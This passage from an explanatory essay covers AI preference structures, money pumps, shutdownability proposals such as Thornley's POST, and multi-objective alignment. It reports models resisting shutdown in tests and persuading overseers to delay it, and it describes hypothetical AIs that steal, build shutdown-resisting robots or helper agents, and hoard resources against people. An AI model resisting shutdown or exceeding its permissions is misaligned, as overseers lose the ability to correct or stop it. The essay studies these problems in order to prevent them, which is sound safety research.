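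The last condition fits the example awkwardly. John and David consider only the next pizza when they trade, but they think about the future when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might supply the foresight. They also expect the argument to work for members who always look ahead, but they don't prove it. Petersen's planning agents avoid dominated outcomes without a contract, so the gain from a contract may depend on shortsighted trading.

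Markets are a test of how strong this pressure is. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if a market doesn't act as a single agent, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Most economists think real markets don't act as single agents, even though traders have had a long time and strong incentives to arrange such deals. So either the contracts are hard to write, or the gains are too small to justify the effort.

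A committee with a cycle could make a contract too, though Wentworth and Lorell don't consider this case. Suppose three subagents rank the cups A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and decide by majority vote, so a trader can charge them for trading round the cycle. If they draw lots to decide whose ranking governs from then on, each has an equal chance of getting its first, second or third choice, and together they avoid the trader's fees. But if A-B-C wins, the other two subagents both prefer C to A and have enough votes to cancel the contract. The contract lasts only if the losers also lose their votes. Even then, chance decides the outcome, so two copies of the same AI could make this contract and end up with different values.

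## Would values without a top rank prevent single-goal maximization?

An agent whose values have no top rank could still devote all its resources to one goal. A preference cycle can consist entirely of outcomes in which all resources go to one goal. Preferential gaps allow an agent to balance its goals but don't require it to. Developers may still be able to use one particular gap to make an AI accept shutdown. An agent with several objectives spreads its resources among them only if its rule for combining the objectives favours spreading.

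### No highest good

The usual example of single-goal maximization is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It would turn farmland and power stations into paperclip factories, because nothing it destroyed would matter to it. McCulloch's six-neuron animal had no highest good, and an agent like that might seem safer because it would have no goal for which to sacrifice everything else. On this view, if one goal began to dominate, the agent would prefer to pursue another. Developers wouldn't even have to find the right goal, because no single goal would ever control the agent's behavior.

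A "highest good" can mean either a goal that outranks all the others or the outcome the agent likes best. The paperclip maximizer has a top goal but no best outcome, since one more paperclip is always better. A person who wants moderate amounts of work, friendship and sleep may well have a best outcome, but it wouldn't devote everything to a single goal.

Suppose an AI has 30 units of electricity to divide among a hospital, a waterworks and a factory. Whether it leaves two of them without power depends on how it ranks all the possible divisions, including the balanced ones.

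### A cycle of extremes

Suppose the AI prefers giving all 30 units of power to the hospital over giving them to the waterworks, the waterworks over the factory, and the factory over the hospital. It ranks none of these three outcomes highest, yet each leaves two sites without power.

The cycle doesn't determine where an even split would rank. If the AI likes the even split less than each of the three extremes, it will never choose the split, and even a maximal lottery would only pick at random which site gets everything. If the AI prefers the even split to all three extremes, the split is its highest good among the four options, and that preference, rather than the cycle, protects the three sites.

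A cyclic AI may also want as many resources as any other AI, because each site can use more electricity, and it may waste more of them. If moving the supply between sites loses a tenth of it, an AI that starts with 30 units has 27 after one move, 24.3 after two, and about 21.9 when it returns to the first site. An AI that had settled on one site would still have all 30. If the cyclic AI foresaw the waste and couldn't stop itself, it would have a reason to gather more electricity in advance.

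When a trader exploits an AI's cyclic preferences, the trader gains the resources the AI loses. If the trader is another AI that cares only about paperclips, those preferences will have helped a single-goal maximizer.

### Draining a hostile AI

Goldstein proposes using money pumps against a hostile AI in a scenario set in 2040, when language models outperform people at every task and companies have given them large resources throughout the economy. The models then begin to pursue goals that conflict with people's. People could repeatedly offer them the same choices, taking some of their resources each time. Goldstein adds that, at least at first, the trick would work even if the models knew about it, because they would still act by predicting words.

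If an AI lost 0.1% of its resources with each swap, it would have half of them left after 693 swaps. But if its resources also grew by 1% a day, about ten swaps a day would only cancel that growth.

The plan assumes that the AI's preferences are cyclic and that people can make each offer in a fresh conversation, since a model that sees its earlier answers can stay consistent. It also assumes that a hostile AI would keep trading with the people it opposed. Anyone who could erase the AI's memory before every offer could probably also switch it off, so they wouldn't need a money pump.

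Goldstein suggests keeping conversations short, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long conversations led it to threaten users. But an agent whose preferences exist only within one conversation can't expect the next conversation to pursue its goals. Goldstein thinks such an agent might resist a restart as a form of death, whereas a model with the same preferences in every conversation would have less reason to.

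### Gaps allow extremes too

Now suppose the AI prefers one division of the electricity to another only if every site gets at least as much and some site gets more. It then has a preferential gap between any two divisions that use all 30 units. There are 496 such divisions in whole units, and three give everything to one site. The AI may choose an even split, but its preferences give it no reason to avoid those three.

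A gap in an AI's preferences can be more useful when developers design it to counter a particular motive, such as the motive to avoid shutdown. An AI with almost any goal could achieve more by staying switched on, so it may have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goal is harmless.

Researchers disagree about how strong that motive would be. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, building on work by Alexander Turner and others, start with a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice. They then swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer best. When there are many such states, most of the resulting reward functions favour staying on.

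Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training doesn't make all these reward functions equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to Turner's own argument on similar grounds, saying that knowing what happens under most such rearrangements tells us little about how a given agent will behave.

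Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the problem, and notes that the task involved no serious harm.

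### How a gap could remove the motive to resist

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a backup for AIs that have learned the wrong goals and have no reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Developers would train an AI to have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

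Indifference between stopping today and stopping tomorrow wouldn't be enough, because the chance to make one more paperclip tomorrow would make the agent prefer stopping tomorrow. Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between the two, no matter how much one option is improved.

Thornley argues that choosing at random between shutdown times wouldn't lead an AI to resist shutdown half the time, because real actions rarely fix when shutdown happens. They make an earlier or later shutdown more likely, and a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, someone with no preference among five flavours of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.

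Thornley's main example is an AI that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a later shutdown much more likely:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximized its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. The AI with the gap compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it doesn't resist.

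This AI still pursues the single goal of maximizing paperclips, and the gap does not change that. People are protected because they can switch it off once they notice what it is doing.

The AI can still invest for the future. Under an extended version of the rule, it adds up the value of each action across the possible shutdown times, ignoring how likely each time is. Suppose it can make $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. Taking the dollar gives it $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of $2. Investing gives it nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of $3, so it invests.

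Thornley expects that every action available to a competent AI will leave some chance of shutdown at each possible time. If so, the extended rule gives the AI complete preferences over all the choices it will face. The AI would still violate independence, the condition on lotteries that expected-utility maximizers must meet. An AI with incomplete preferences can also avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan.

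### What the gap could cost

An AI that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI earns money for its user. It can work for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it will make another $100 whichever it chose. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the AI steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and train it not to steal.

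An AI might also arrange in advance to resist only when its prospects are good. Suppose it has earned $2 and is about to learn from a coin toss whether it could earn another $3:

| | No robot | With a robot that resists shutdown if the news is good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news, late shutdown, $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good news, early shutdown, $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good news, late shutdown, $5 | 10% | 40% |
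| Average if shutdown comes late | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The robot doesn't change the AI's earnings if shutdown comes early and raises its average earnings if shutdown comes late, so the AI would build the robot if doing so cost nothing. Thornley expects such arrangements to cost enough to deter the AI. In this example, under the extended rule, a robot that cost more than about 42 cents wouldn't be worth building.

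The AI might also create helper agents that resist shutdown. Thornley argues that exact copies would have the same gap, and that making capable agents without it would be difficult. But in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a commenter defending the proposal concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. If creating other agents looked good enough for each possible shutdown time, the AI would do it, though it wouldn't give up anything to hide them.

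Thorstad objects mainly that the gap makes an AI less useful. He describes a simple game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins, but an agent with the gap presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax evader who argues that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

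Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, between the AI and a tax evader who ignores the risk of jail. The tax evader defeats his own aims because he prefers keeping his freedom to saving the money. The AI has no preference for a later shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. On this argument the AI is rational, but its user still loses the coins.

Thorstad also thinks the proposal may solve the wrong problem. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cared about people's wishes could take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. This is a good reason to expect well-trained AIs to comply, but Thornley's gap is meant for an AI that doesn't care about people's wishes.

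### Training the gap

To produce the gap, researchers have an agent face the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. They reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same shutdown time:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected before the shutdown time it chose, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of possible shutdown times, and a is the number of times it has already chosen this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two shutdown times, and the agent is in its third round. If it picks the time it chose in both earlier rounds, its reward is multiplied by 0.9. If it picks the other time, its reward is multiplied by about 1.11. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random each time. Dividing by m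 removes the advantage of shutting down later to reach a bigger coin.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. On a scale where 1 means choosing evenly between two shutdown times, the new agents scored about 0.75 and ordinary agents scored 0. The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available before the shutdown time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. That measure doesn't count coins they missed by choosing an earlier shutdown, which is the loss that concerns Thorstad.

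Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, and gave it 100 written scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for an ordinarily trained version. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the theory predicts a rate of 0% and a model that had learned to answer at random would score about 50%.

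*Towards shutdownable agents* reports newer results that are harder to explain as random choice. The researchers trained two larger language models on 2,048 prompts, then gave them 500 prompts of a different kind, in which delaying shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score for each shutdown time:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown, before training | 62% | 42% |
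| The same, after training | 30% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer, before training | 59% | 53% |
| The same, after training | 1% | 0% |

Both models ended up well below 50%, as the theory predicts. In further tests, Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised its score for each shutdown time. Llama became reluctant even then, so it may have learned a simpler rule: avoid influencing shutdown. That may be just as good for safety, but it isn't the gap that the theory describes.

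A 30% chance of interfering is still far too high for an AI that could do serious damage. The models also chose from a short list of answers about imaginary tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work, lets the agent check that the request is genuine, and measures whether the agent stops. Researchers could use this test to compare models trained to have the gap with ordinary ones.

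### How an agent combines its goals

Plural objectives are the most direct way to keep one goal from taking everything, but their effect depends on how the agent combines them. Let x, y and z be the units of electricity that the AI gives to the hospital, the waterworks and the factory:

| What the AI maximizes | Hospital | Waterworks | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2y + 3z | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| x² + y² + z² | All 30 units go to one site, and it doesn't matter which | | |
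| √x + √y + √z | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| √x + 2√y + 3√z | 2.1 | 8.6 | 19.3 |

Under the first rule, a unit is always worth 3 at the factory and less elsewhere, so the factory gets everything. The second rule treats the three sites equally, but each extra unit at a site is worth more than the last, so the AI still concentrates its supply. With square roots, each extra unit is worth less than the last, so the first unit at a site adds 1 and the eleventh adds about 0.15. An even split scores about 9.5, compared with 5.5 for giving everything to one site.

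All four rules are ordinary utility functions, so they compare every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. The two square-root rules each have a single best division. Diminishing returns protect the three sites, and an agent can have them while ranking every outcome on one scale.

Diminishing returns protect only the goals that the rule includes. A school that doesn't appear in the formula gets no electricity under any of the four rules. Diminishing returns also don't limit how much electricity the AI would seek in total. If it maximized √x + √y + √z with 3,000 units, it would give 1,000 to each site, and more electricity would still increase the sum.

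Thorstad makes a stronger case for plural objectives. Staying switched on might help an AI achieve one of its goals without helping with its goals as a whole, since those could include respecting what people want. But he acknowledges that this depends on which goals the AI has and how much weight it gives them. Having several goals doesn't help if none of them gives the AI a reason to obey people, or if the one that does has very little weight.

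In 2018 Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that aligning AI with human values is a problem with several objectives, because ethical, legal and safety rules all require weighing factors that can conflict. They proposed that an AI should keep a separate score for each objective and choose by a rule other than a weighted sum. An invented example shows what a weighted sum can miss:

| Policy | Safety | Performance |
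|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 |

If the weights on performance and safety add up to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted score of 4, and at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more. The balanced policy therefore loses under any choice of weights. It would win instead if the AI judged each policy by the lower of its two scores, or if it required a safety score of at least 3 and then maximized performance.

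The designer also has to decide how such a rule treats chance. A coin toss between the cautious and reckless policies averages 5 on both objectives, so an AI that judged policies by their average scores would prefer it to the balanced policy. But either result of the toss scores zero on one objective, so an AI that judged each possible result by its lower score would reject the coin toss.

Keeping the scores separate lets developers see which objective is scoring poorly, but the AI can still have an overall ranking. For example, judging each policy by the lower of its two scores ranks the balanced policy first and the other two equal.

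### Goals with a target

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have studied goals with a set point, where too much is as bad as too little. Body temperature has a set point, as does the steam-engine governor that McCulloch used to explain purpose. If each of the three sites needs 8 units and the AI loses points for going over or under, it uses 24 of its 30 units. Given 3,000 units, it would still use 24. Such targets limit the AI's total consumption, which diminishing returns alone don't do.

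Even an AI with a modest target might acquire extra resources to be surer of meeting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI whose goal is to make only a fixed number of paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to check that it hasn't miscounted. An AI that must keep a hospital supplied with 8 units of power might build spare power stations and guard them against interference, including from people. To prevent this, designers could also limit how much certainty the AI seeks or how much effort it uses.

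Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could pursue such targets over many steps. The models often did well at first, so they seemed to understand the task. But in some runs they later began to increase a quantity without limit, or pursued one objective and neglected the others, and they usually didn't recover. So giving a model several limited goals in its instructions doesn't guarantee that it will keep acting on them.

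### Beyond one preference ordering

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects more broadly to treating human values as one preference ordering for an AI to maximize. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values can't be measured on a common scale. A utility function records which option a person chose but not why, so it may give poor guidance when the situation changes.

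One formula they criticize is a standard one for learning from people's choices. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, it treats a preferential gap as a tie that a small improvement to either option would break.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing gaps with several numbers per option, or with ranges. They also argue that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality, and that developers could build AI tools whose preferences are consistent only within a particular job. Thornley credits them with the idea that his kind of gap has wider uses. For example, an AI tutor could prefer good explanations to bad ones but have no preference about which subject a student chooses, so it would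 have no motive to steer the student towards easier subjects.

Their larger proposal is that the people affected by an AI negotiate standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that developers align the AI with those standards. A good assistant wouldn't take over a power station to speed up a report, even if its user wanted the report sooner. Such a standard limits the AI more directly than the lack of a highest good would, because it rules out the extreme action itself. But developers would still have to train the AI to follow the standard. If they did so by rewarding it for looking like a good assistant, it might learn to care only about the reward.
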